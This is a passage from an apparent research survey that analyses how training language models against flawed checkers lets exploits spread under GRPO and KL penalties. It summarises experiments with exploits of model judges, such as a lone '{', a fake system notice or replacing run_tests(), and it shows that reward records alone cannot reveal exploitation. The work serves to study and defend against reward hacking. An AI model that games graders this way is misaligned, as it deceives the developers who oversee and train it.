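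All three outputs in that simulation stood for correct solutions, but calling one of them an exploit would not change the runs, because the update depends only on the reward. So if an exploit and a correct solution start out about equally common on a task, chance in the early samples could determine which one the model learns.

The factor 1 − *V* slows the drift between answers toward zero as the share that pass approaches one, and the drift stops once the policy always passes. Lochab and colleagues describe the objective as indifferent among such policies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pull toward one outcome to the expected-reward objective itself. These descriptions are compatible because the objective is flat once every answer passes, while before that point its gradient weights each answer by that answer's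 current probability.

Lochab and colleagues' remedy shifts some of the training update from common accepted answers to rare ones, aiming to make all accepted answers equally likely. In mathematics training with three models, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points over GRPO. With a flawed checker, though, the method would treat an exploit that passes like any other accepted answer, promoting it while it was rare and holding it back once it became common.

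### What a KL penalty preserves

A KL penalty changes the optimum. For one task, with $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

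$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted answer has *r* = 1, so the optimum multiplies each one's starting probability by the same number. Their proportions therefore stay exactly as they were in the starting model. If exploits made up 15 percent of rewarded answers before training, they make up 15 percent at the optimum.

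Exploits still become more frequent. With a weak penalty, rejected answers almost disappear on the task with *s* = 0.05, so passing exploits grow from 0.9 percent of all answers to about 15 percent, and correct answers grow from 5 percent to about 85 percent. The final exploit rate approaches the starting share *q*, which was 1.5 percent at *s* = 0.6 and 82 percent at *s* = 0.002. Harder tasks end with more exploitation in this case, but the increase is gradual, with no abrupt change where *s* equals *k*.

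With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, a model that always exploits the checker, one that always solves the task, and any mixture of the two all earn the maximum reward of 1. Even a tiny penalty favors the mixture closest to the starting model. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the best model approaches what Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its rejected answers removed.

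The same penalty strength has different effects on easy and hard tasks. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90 percent pass rate at the optimum requires a $\beta$ of about 0.23 if the starting model passes 10 percent of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. With $\beta$ at 0.23 on the task with *s* = 0.002, only about 47 percent of answers pass at the optimum, and exploits make up 39 percent of all answers instead of 82 percent. A fixed penalty thus limits exploitation on hard tasks, but it limits correct answers there just as much.

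The results above assume that training can adjust each answer separately. If it can change only the general tendency to exploit, the same derivation applies with average rewards, and the optimum multiplies the odds of exploiting by $e^{(k-s)/\beta}$. The table compares the two optima for $\beta$ = 0.1, starting from *e* = 0.01 and *k* = 0.9 as before.

| Honest success rate *s* | Exploits at the optimum, separate answers | Exploits at the optimum, one general tendency |
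|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 98% |
| 0.002 | 82% | 99% |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for strategies with unequal expected rewards. It uses a forward KL penalty, which grows without limit as the probability of any of the starting model's strategies approaches zero. The penalty keeps the probability of each of these strategies above zero, but the optimum still concentrates on the one with the highest expected reward once the reward gap is large relative to $\beta$. At *s* = 0.05 in the example above, the paper's bound implies that at most 12 percent of attempts are honest.

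### Penalties and shares in practice

Training may also miss the optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass. The trained model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't use the first symbol directly when choosing the last, and it can't reproduce the filtered mixture. At $\beta$ = 0.2 it put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta$ = 0.1 it put 97 percent on 000 alone. A richer model that could represent the filtered mixture also collapsed when the penalty was small. The same effect may favor a short, fixed exploit, since repeating one text is easier to learn than keeping many solutions in proportion.

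Preserving the starting mixture of solutions can also lower the chance of a correct answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests two methods on a model with half a billion parameters: KL penalties and retraining on stored correct solutions. On one family of tasks, a KL penalty of 0.3 kept the solutions as varied as at the start, and the chance that at least one of eight answers was correct was 0.825, compared with 0.797 for retraining. On a family of mathematics tasks, that chance was only 0.207 with the same penalty, compared with 0.816 for retraining.

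Li, Pandey and Chen tested the effect on exploits directly in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with only 100 possible answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. When the checker accepted each designated wrong answer on a single problem, training without a penalty cut the exploit share by about 10 percentage points. A penalty of 0.3 kept the share at its starting value, as the derivation predicts. But accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent, partly because the penalty preserved exploits that training would otherwise have removed.

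They also point out that although the derivation fixes the mix of accepted answers on each task, the share pooled over all tasks can still change, because training raises the pass rate more on some tasks than on others. Take one task with *s* = 0.6 and one with *s* = 0.002. Before training, exploits make up about 3 percent of the pooled rewarded answers, since nearly all of these come from the easier task. Once every answer passes, each task contributes equally and the pooled share is about 42 percent, even though neither task's own mix has changed. In Li, Pandey and Chen's environment, this effect alone added 5.7 percentage points to the pooled share. A rising pooled share is therefore weak evidence that training favors exploits over correct answers on any given task.

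### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin's analysis in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* covers both kinds of learning. It treats training as following the exact gradient in small steps. Because the checker in their analysis accepts every correct answer, the pass rate *V* splits into passing exploits, *Vq*, and correct answers, *V*(1 − *q*). Writing a dot for the rate of change, correct answers change at the rate

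$$(1-q)\,\dot V - V\,\dot q$$

When reward is rising, correctness falls if $V\dot q > (1-q)\dot V$, which is the earlier condition for reward hacking in symbols. A growing exploit share does not by itself mean that the model is getting worse at the task. If the pass rate climbs from 60 to 70 percent while the exploit share goes from 30 to 35 percent, correct answers still increase, from 42 to 45.5 percent. If the exploit share goes to 45 percent instead, correct answers drop to 38.5 percent, even though the reward curve is the same.

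A formula also makes precise the two terms that drive the exploit share, hack bias and correctness-to-hack leakage. Let $g_H$, $g_G$ and $g_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of passing exploits, correct answers and rejected answers. The log-odds of the exploit share, $\ell = \ln(q/(1-q))$, then change at the rate

$$\dot\ell = V(1-V)\Big[\underbrace{(g_H - g_G)\cdot(g_G - g_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert g_H - g_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

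Hack bias exists because exploits contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the rewards. Leakage comes from how the network's parameters connect different kinds of answer.

With separate scores for one correct answer, one exploit and one failing answer, leakage is −1 and the squared distance between $g_H$ and $g_G$ is 2. The bracket becomes 2*q* − 1, so exploits gain exactly when they already make up more than half of the rewarded answers, and the threshold is the equal-share crossing. If the network can adjust only one general tendency, the same formula reduces to comparing *k* with *s*. The threshold is different for other networks.

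Moya and colleagues built an example with a threshold of one quarter. It has eight prompts with 48 possible answers each, divided equally among correct answers, exploits and rejected answers, and a policy whose parameters are shared across all of them. Two thirds of sampled answers pass at the start. Leakage starts at −1 and hack bias at 4*q*. They varied only the starting exploit share:

| Starting exploit share | Leakage plus hack bias at the start | Correct answers during training |
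|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | Rise |
| 30% | +0.2 | Rise, then fall |
| 50% | +1.0 | Fall throughout |

Reward rose in all three cases. Correct answers and exploits always passed, so the difference came from how common the exploits were at the start, not how well they worked. A small neural network, which can also learn its own internal representation of the answers, showed the same pattern.

The rejected answers also affected training. Moya and colleagues held the starting exploit share at 30 percent and changed only the features of the rejected answers, setting leakage to +1, −1 or −3. Correctness declined early at +1, later at −1 and not at all at −3. Training can therefore go differently on two tasks with the same *s*, *k* and *e* if the model fails at them in different ways.

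### Why the reward record can't reveal the share

The exploit share matters for all of these results, but it can't be determined from the rewards. A model with a 60 percent pass rate might solve 60 percent of its tasks, or it might solve 20 percent and exploit the checker on another 40 percent. Moya and colleagues prove that a longer or more detailed record doesn't help, even if it includes every prompt, answer and reward, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

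The proof compares two runs with the same starting model, checker and random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in the first run, but some are wrong in the second. Both runs sample the same first answer, receive the same reward and make the same update, so they sample the same second answer, and so on. None of these steps depends on whether an accepted answer is correct, so the two records are identical. An alarm that uses only the record must therefore go off in both runs or in neither. Even if we know that exploits exist, the record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. For the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can be guaranteed to reduce exploits without also reducing correct answers, because if the two groups swapped labels, the same correction would reduce correct answers instead of exploits.

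The proof allows correctness to be any labeling consistent with the checker, which is a strong assumption. A person who reads an answer and sees that it replaces run_tests() can rule out many of these labelings because they know what the task requires. Moya and colleagues acknowledge this. The result applies to reward curves and to monitors whose only information about the task is the checker's verdicts, so inspecting the answers can still be useful.

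### A language model that copies the hint

Moya and colleagues then tested their account on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each task gave six digits and a table that replaced each digit with a pair, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The checker compared only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and at least one error before it, so a model could pass by copying the hint.

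The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO without a KL penalty for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers to each. They used two mixtures, with five training runs from each. The results are averages on tasks that the model hadn't seen in training:

| Mixture (correct / copied / rejected) | Stage | Pass rate | Correct | Exploit share of rewarded answers |
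|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40 | Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | Before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 61.2% |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

After only 320 sampled answers, a model went from solving almost a third of the tasks to solving almost none, while its reward approached the maximum. The pattern therefore persists with noisy gradients and ordinary optimizers. The result doesn't show whether success per attempt or share of rewarded answers drove the change, because both favored the exploit. Exploits already made up more than half of the rewarded answers, and copying twelve digits is presumably more reliable than working them out. Separating the effects of the two measures would require a reliable exploit that starts out rare, on tasks the model often solves.

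In further runs from the 30/30/40 mixture, the researchers audited accepted answers to get the missing information about which were correct. They used these audits to estimate which parameter changes made exploits more likely, removed the part of that estimate that would alter the pass rate, and moved the parameters in the opposite direction. Correctness reached 97.2 percent when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2 percent when they audited a random quarter, about 72 answers per run.

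## Rare rewards and the weight of a single exploit

The one-choice model uses averages, but GRPO learns from small groups of answers, and on a hard task most groups contain no pass. The argument about difficulty assumes that a rare pass affects the model only in proportion to how often it occurs. Whether this is true depends on how much weight GRPO gives to the few groups that contain a pass.

### Groups with no pass

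If each answer to a task passes independently with probability *V*, a group of *G* answers gets identical rewards with probability

$$V^G + (1-V)^G$$

At a pass rate of 0.02 and eight answers per group, the chance that all eight answers get the same reward is almost exactly 0.98⁸, so 85 percent of groups produce no update from the reward. *ExTra* (2026) notes that only a KL penalty, if training uses one, still contributes an update for such a group.

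A real coding run reached this state. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on worked solutions for almost six passes through the data, which left its answers with little variety. During reinforcement learning, its pass rate on test problems fell from about 19 percent to 2 percent by step 200. They calculate that more than half of all groups of eight are unanimous once the pass rate drops below 8.3 percent, or below 2.1 percent for groups of 32. Training hadn't stopped entirely, since the model's chance of solving a problem within ten tries recovered from 18 to 33 percent by step 400.

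The 85 percent figure is calculated from an average pass rate, and the true share was probably higher. If attempts pass 10 percent of the time on one task in five and never on the rest, the average is still 2 percent, but 89 percent of groups are unanimous. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) also cites evidence that real groups are unanimous more often than independent sampling predicts.

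Unanimous groups are common even on ordinary training sets. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used 215,608 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had tried 64 times each. With eight answers per group, 44 percent of groups would give no update because the answers all fail or all pass. With 64 answers per group, 17 percent still would give none.

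On an impossible task, honest attempts earn no reward, however large the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never samples a correct answer, because there is no reward to learn from. A flawed checker provides a reward by passing exploits. The earlier exploit passes nine times in ten, and the model tries it in one answer in 100. If no honest attempt can pass, about 7 percent of groups of eight contain a pass, and every pass is an exploit. If honest attempts pass 2 percent of the time, about 21 percent of groups contain a pass, and only 31 percent of the passes are exploits.

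DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards groups whose attempts all receive the same reward and samples more until the batch is full. This avoids wasted effort on a hard, solvable task, but on an impossible task, every group DAPO keeps contains a passing exploit.

### The advantage of a lone pass

Suppose *m* of the *G* answers in a group pass, and write *v* for the share *m*/*G*. The average reward is *v*. Because rewards are 0 or 1, their variance is *v*(1 − *v*). Standard GRPO therefore gives passing and failing answers the advantages

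$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

Without the division by the standard deviation, they are simply 1 − *v* and −*v*. For a group of eight:

| Passes in the group | Pass, with division | Fail, with division | Pass, without | Fail, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
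| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |

(Some programs use the sample standard deviation, as in the derivation in *SPPO* (2026), which lowers the lone pass from 2.65 to 2.47.)

When only one of eight answers in a group passes, it gets seven times the advantage that each passing answer gets when seven pass. Subtracting the group average is enough to produce this ratio, and dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change it.

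A lone passing answer gets all the credit, but its group's update is somewhat smaller than an evenly split group's. Bay and Yearick prove that a GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average direction that makes its passing answers more likely and the average direction that makes its failing answers more likely. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a group with one pass and 0.5 for an evenly split one.

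In the one-choice model, a group's push on the log-odds *z* equals the total advantage of its exploits, because advantages within a group sum to zero. On a task with *s* = 0.02, a single exploit that passes alongside seven honest failures therefore pushes *z* up by 2.65. If the exploit fails, there is an 87 percent chance that all seven honest attempts fail too, in which case there is no update. In most of the remaining cases, the failed exploit pushes *z* down by 0.38.

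Trying an exploit on a hard task thus has a large upside and almost no downside. On an easy task, where almost every attempt passes, an exploit gains little if it passes and loses 2.65 if it is the only attempt that fails.

### What the division changes

These lopsided amounts could still average out to the plain comparison of *k* and *s*, and without the division they do. If an answer passes, the expected average of its group is (1 + (*G* − 1)*V*)/*G*, which leaves an expected advantage of (1 − *V*)(*G* − 1)/*G*. A failing answer gets −*V*(*G* − 1)/*G*. The difference between them is (*G* − 1)/*G*, or 7/8 in a group of eight, whatever the pass rate. So the expected update is

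$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] \;\propto\; \tfrac{7}{8}\,e(1-e)(k-s)$$

The large advantages of lone passes exactly offset the groups that give no update. So for this version of the method, the premise that rare rewards get no special treatment is correct on average, though individual updates are noisy.

With the division, the expected edge of a pass over a failure is the average standard deviation of a group divided by *V*(1 − *V*), which does vary with the pass rate:

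| Pass rate *V* | Unanimous groups of eight | Edge of a pass, with division | Edge of a pass, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 2.57 | 0.875 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 2.11 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 1% | 1.86 | 0.875 |
| 0.80 | 17% | 2.11 | 0.875 |
| 0.98 | 85% | 2.57 | 0.875 |

Hard tasks get extra weight, about 39 percent more at *V* = 0.02 than at *V* = 0.5, but very easy tasks get the same increase. The edge can't exceed √7 (about 2.65) in a group of eight or about 7.9 in a group of 64, so larger groups allow a stronger distortion.

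Liu and colleagues named this the question-level difficulty bias and removed the division in a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). On any single task, the change affects only how fast exploitation grows or shrinks, because the direction still depends on *k* − *s*.

The division can also change whether exploitation grows or declines across tasks. Suppose an exploit that passes 40 percent of the time is still rarely used, and a single tendency governs its use on two tasks, one with *s* = 0.02 and one with *s* = 0.8. Without the division, the hard task pulls toward the exploit by 0.38 and the easy task pulls away from it by 0.40, so exploitation declines slightly. With the division, the pull toward the exploit is about 0.98 and the pull away is about 0.84, so exploitation grows.

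A reversal like that can happen only when the exploit and the solution are closely matched. Bay and Yearick found that, for the mix of difficulties in their mathematics problems, the division raised the share of the update going to very hard and very easy problems from 14.3 to 17.0 percent at eight answers per group. They also simulated 6,000 tasks, each with its own adjustable pass rate. After 150 steps, the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Removing the division therefore slows learning on hard tasks, for both exploits and solutions.

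Dr. GRPO also drops a division by answer length, which may matter more for short exploits. In the original method, each token of a short passing answer, such as one that replaces run_tests() in two lines, gets more weight than each token of a long worked solution. The two methods differ much more if failed answers can earn partial credit. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) describes experiments in which GRPO's division magnified small differences among failures until the model collapsed into very short answers. Training without that division avoided the collapse.

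Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) think passes on hard tasks get too little weight. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, they look only at groups that produce an update and compare each answer's advantage with the advantage it would have if the group average equaled the model's true pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.02, a passing answer should have an advantage of 0.98, but a lone pass in a group of eight gets only 0.875. When advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, the figures are 7.0 and 2.65.

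This is compatible with the difficulty bias because Liu and colleagues compare the weights of different tasks, while Yang and colleagues compare a small group with an unlimited one. Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that gives more weight to passes on hard tasks. It raised accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, but with a flawed checker it would also give more weight to a lone exploit.

### Whatever passes first

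A lone honest solution gets the same 2.65 as a lone exploit. Rare rewards therefore amplify any answer that passes, and on a hard task the first pass can matter a great deal. The chance that this first pass is an exploit equals the exploit share of rewarded answers, which is 31 percent in the example with *s* = 0.02 and 82 percent with *s* = 0.002.

A rare solution and a rare exploit may still affect later training differently. In the one-choice model, a group of only honest attempts leaves *z* unchanged, whether or not one of them passes, because the group contains no exploit to make less likely. A passing solution becomes more likely, but how much this helps on other hard tasks depends on how far the solution generalizes, while an answer that replaces run_tests() generalizes to every task in the set.

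Some passes on hard tasks are lucky guesses rather than solutions or exploits of a bug. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lucky guess gets the same advantage as a reasoned answer, 3.87 for a lone pass in a group of 16. In a standard set of about 7,400 competition-style mathematics problems, they found that 24 percent of the answers are whole numbers from −10 to 10. A random guess in that range has a 1 in 21 (4.8 percent) chance of being right on these problems.

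Guessing thus works as an exploit even when the checker has no bug. It has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only on tasks the model solves less than about 5 percent of the time, so it fits the argument about difficulty better than most exploits of faulty code do.

To limit the effect, Wang and colleagues gave every passing answer the same advantage, however rare passes were in its group. With a half-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy from 38.5 to 43.1 percent on four benchmarks with few possible answers, but accuracy stayed at about 30 percent on four benchmarks with open answers. Dr. GRPO scored 38.6 percent on the first four, so removing the division alone didn't help.

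*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found a related problem in honest attempts. A language model graded the reasoning behind correct answers and gave lower grades on problems that the model being trained had rarely solved at the start of training. A model may therefore learn less about solving a hard task from its few honest passes than their number suggests.

### Predicting which exploit wins

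In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how reward rarity and task difficulty affect real exploits of language-model judges. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program, which the model never saw, recorded whether each answer was actually correct.

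They used seven judges with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. The exploits were 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a fake system instruction to approve the answer, and a claim to be correct with no supporting work. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each kind on 471 problems.

The model almost never produced these patterns by itself (19 of 174,760 answers matched any of them), so the researchers planted them. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter with the patterns, each of which made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting models to separate how often the model tried a pattern from how often a judge accepted it. The experiments therefore show which planted exploit wins, but provide little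 evidence about whether a model this small would discover one. In three control runs without planted patterns, no exploitation took hold.

Their predictor, exposure, is the rate at which the starting model produces a pattern times the rate at which the judge accepts it. This is the product *ek* from the comparison of rewarded answers, measured before training. Each step used 32 problems with eight answers each, so multiplying exposure by 256 gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once its share of test answers, counting only wrong answers that the judge accepted, had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

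Exploitation appeared in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate came first in only six, and the one that the model tried most often in only two. No pattern with an initial exposure below 1.92 rewarded answers per step took hold within the 300 steps.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether models would exploit it. A fine-tuned version of one judge graded normal answers more accurately than the original (98 against 93 percent), but it accepted the answer "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. Models exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three hard-problem runs and the original in only one.

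The researchers did six more runs with only two planted patterns each. The two patterns together appeared in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, and the researchers recorded their predictions before training. They chose each pair so that the model tried one pattern more often while the judge accepted the other more often. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Pattern | Share of answers at the start | Judge accepts | Rewarded answers per step | Takes hold at step |
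|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to have used advanced algorithms | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | 60 |
| Claim of proof with no work | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | never |
| Claim of proof with no work | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | never |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | 50 |

In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure took hold first. In the first pair, both patterns passed far more often than honest work did, but the less reliable one took hold first because it was more common and so made up a larger share of the rewarded answers.

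### Hard and easy problems

To vary difficulty, Lyu and colleagues sampled the original model eight times on each problem. Problems it solved once or twice formed the hard pool, which averaged a 17 percent success rate. Problems it solved five to seven times formed the easy pool, which averaged 76 percent. Four judges were used in both pools, each with three starting models. Exploitation appeared in seven of the 12 hard-pool runs and in none of the 12 matching easy-pool runs.

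The exploits worked equally well in both pools, with judges accepting 14.7 percent of all pattern answers in each. But early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted only 19 to 23 percent of all answers to hard problems, compared with 61 to 67 percent for easy ones. From these averages, Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, making it about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. Without the division by the standard deviation, the figures would be 0.77 to 0.81 and 0.33 to 0.39, still more than double. They didn't train with Dr. GRPO, so whether exploitation would have followed the same pattern remains untested.

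The pools also differ in where their problems came from, which weakens the case that difficulty caused the gap. Among problems from the larger of the two sources, the judges still accepted far fewer answers in the hard pool than in the easy one. But the researchers didn't train on pools from a single source, and all the runs used the same small model.

### Beating the group average

The advantage of an accepted exploit is always positive, so it can't by itself show whether an exploit will grow. The exploits that the judge rejects count too. If the judge accepts a pattern at rate *k* and the average answer at rate *V*, the pattern's expected advantage per attempt is roughly

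$$\frac{k-V}{\sqrt{V(1-V)}}$$

An exploit gains only if the checker accepts it more often than it accepts the group's average answer. With a single exploit, this is equivalent to the familiar condition *k* > *s*, because *k* − *V* = (1 − *e*)(*k* − *s*).

The condition explains much of the difference between the pools. An exploit that passes 61 percent of the time is 40 percentage points above the 21 percent average on hard problems, but three points below the 64 percent average on easy ones. It should therefore spread in the hard pool and fade in the easy one, even though it earns a positive advantage in both whenever it passes.

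This doesn't explain why one easy-pool pattern failed to spread despite starting with 9.4 rewarded answers per step. The highest planted dose was 4 percent, so the judge had presumably accepted this pattern most of the time, much more often than it accepted the average answer. If so, the pattern's expected advantage was positive but smaller than on hard problems, and rising honest success during training could have shrunk it further.

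A run with one pattern blocked shows the condition more directly. Exposure predicted that the fake system notice would take hold, but its use stayed flat. The judge accepted it on 30 percent of problems, barely above the 26 percent for the model's average answer. A pattern with lower exposure but higher acceptance took hold instead. Lyu and colleagues scored each pattern by multiplying its expected advantage by how often the model tries it. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, this score separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, at 0.993 against 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

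Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same rule in general form. Under GRPO, a type of answer becomes more common when its expected advantage is above average and less common when it is below, as in models of natural selection. If answers are sorted into correct and incorrect, the incorrect ones die out when the checker accepts them less often than correct ones, and take over when it accepts them more often. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial checker errors produced both outcomes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with real, incomplete test suites. These accepted some wrong programs but still accepted correct ones more often, and training did not make the wrong ones more common.

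Exploits took over in the experiments with planted patterns even though the judges accepted correct answers far more often than wrong ones overall. This is probably because the wrong answers included both ordinary mistakes, most of which the judges rejected, and exploits, the best of which they accepted most of the time. A model can also produce "{" on any problem, including those it can't solve. A checker's average error rate on wrong answers therefore isn't enough to predict whether a particular exploit will spread.

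### Later takeovers

Exposure predicts only the first exploit to take hold, because it describes the starting model. In six runs, Lyu and colleagues saw a second pattern spread after the first, and in each run the judge accepted the second pattern more often. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the bracket took hold at step 40 and the phrase at step 50. By step 300 the phrase had replaced the bracket, although it started with a third of the bracket's exposure.

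The change in the group average explains this shift. At the start, most answers are honest attempts at hard problems, so the average is low and both patterns score well above it. The bracket collects rewards faster, so it spreads first. As it fills the groups, the average rises toward the bracket's acceptance rate of 69 percent. Honest attempts on hard problems then score far below average, as does any exploit that passes only half the time. "Thought process:" passes 86 percent of the time, so it stays above the average and keeps spreading.

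The model must still be producing the better exploit by then. In the run where the model first settled on the claim about advanced algorithms, the judge accepted that claim 61 percent of the time and the unsupported claim of proof 90 percent of the time. But the model had stopped making the claim of proof before the higher acceptance rate could reinforce it, so it kept using the weaker exploit.

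## Exploits the model rarely or never tries

Policy gradient can't reinforce an exploit that the model never samples, no matter how far *k* exceeds *s*. The argument about difficulty therefore holds only if the model sometimes tries the exploit.

A language model almost never gives a piece of text a probability of exactly zero, but the program that samples its answers can. Deng and colleagues used a common setting that, at each token, keeps the most likely candidates until they cover 95 percent of the probability and discards the rest. An exploit that needs a discarded token can't appear in training, so the model is never rewarded for it. The exploit's probability can still change when the model is trained on other answers, because all answers share the same parameters.

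### Waiting for the first attempt

If each answer tries the exploit with probability *e*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent answers tries it is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

If the model tries an exploit once in 1,000 answers, the chance of at least one attempt is 0.8 percent in a group of eight answers, 6.2 percent in 64 and 23 percent in 256. If it tries the exploit once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 256 contains an attempt about once every 39 steps, and it takes about 117 steps to reach a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

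This formula doesn't include the honest success rate *s*, so harder tasks shorten the wait only if the model tries exploits more often on them, as most models did in the puzzles with a hidden solution file.

### Time until half of answers exploit

The one-choice model also gives the time from a rare first attempt to a takeover. Write *o* for the odds of exploiting, *e*/(1 − *e*), so that *z* = ln *o* and 1/(*e*(1 − *e*)) = *o* + 2 + 1/*o*. With time in units that absorb the step size, *z* grows at the rate *e*(1 − *e*)(*k* − *s*). Half of the answers exploit when *o* = 1, so starting from odds $o_0$ the time needed is

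$$T=\frac{1}{k-s}\int_{o_0}^{1}\left(1+\frac{2}{o}+\frac{1}{o^2}\right)do=\frac{1/o_0-o_0+2\ln(1/o_0)}{k-s}$$

For *e* = 0.01 the numerator is 99 − 0.01 + 9.19, which rounds to the earlier figure of 108. The table gives *T* for an exploit that passes nine times in ten.

| Starting exploit rate | *s* = 0.6 | *s* = 0.05 | *s* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 361 | 127 | 120 |
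| 0.001 | 3,380 | 1,190 | 1,130 |
| 0.0001 | 33,400 | 11,800 | 11,100 |

Only the ratios between these times carry over to a real run, since the units aren't training steps. Lowering *s* from 0.6 to 0.05 makes the takeover about three times as fast. Lowering the starting rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 makes it take more than 90 times as long. An exploit that starts at one in 10,000 on a hard task therefore takes 33 times as long as one that starts at one in 100 on a task the model already solves six times in ten.

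For a rare exploit, the term 1/$o_0$ dominates, and *T* is roughly 1/(*e*(*k* − *s*)). Experiments with planted exploits of model judges fit this fairly well. Lyu and colleagues found that the step at which exploitation took hold was almost exactly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure. Prime Intellect found that hidden keywords present in as few as 0.16 percent of answers still spread, but later than more common ones.

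The same reasoning explains why no exploit took hold when Lyu and colleagues trained a model without planted patterns against a judge that had proved easy to exploit. Only five of 76,800 answers matched a known exploit. At the model's natural rate, even a judge that accepted every such answer would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. In the main runs, patterns that took hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewards. Collecting 234 at the natural rate would take more than 7,800 steps, and the run lasted 300.

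### A favored exploit can lose ground first

If a policy has only two options, an exploit with the higher success rate becomes more likely from the first update, however slowly, but with three or more options its probability can fall for a long time. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyzes a policy with a separate score for each action. Each score changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage, so a rare action's score rises slowly even if the action is the best one. In the paper's example, three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent. Standard policy gradient first moved the policy toward an inferior action and needed more than 7,000 updates to escape.

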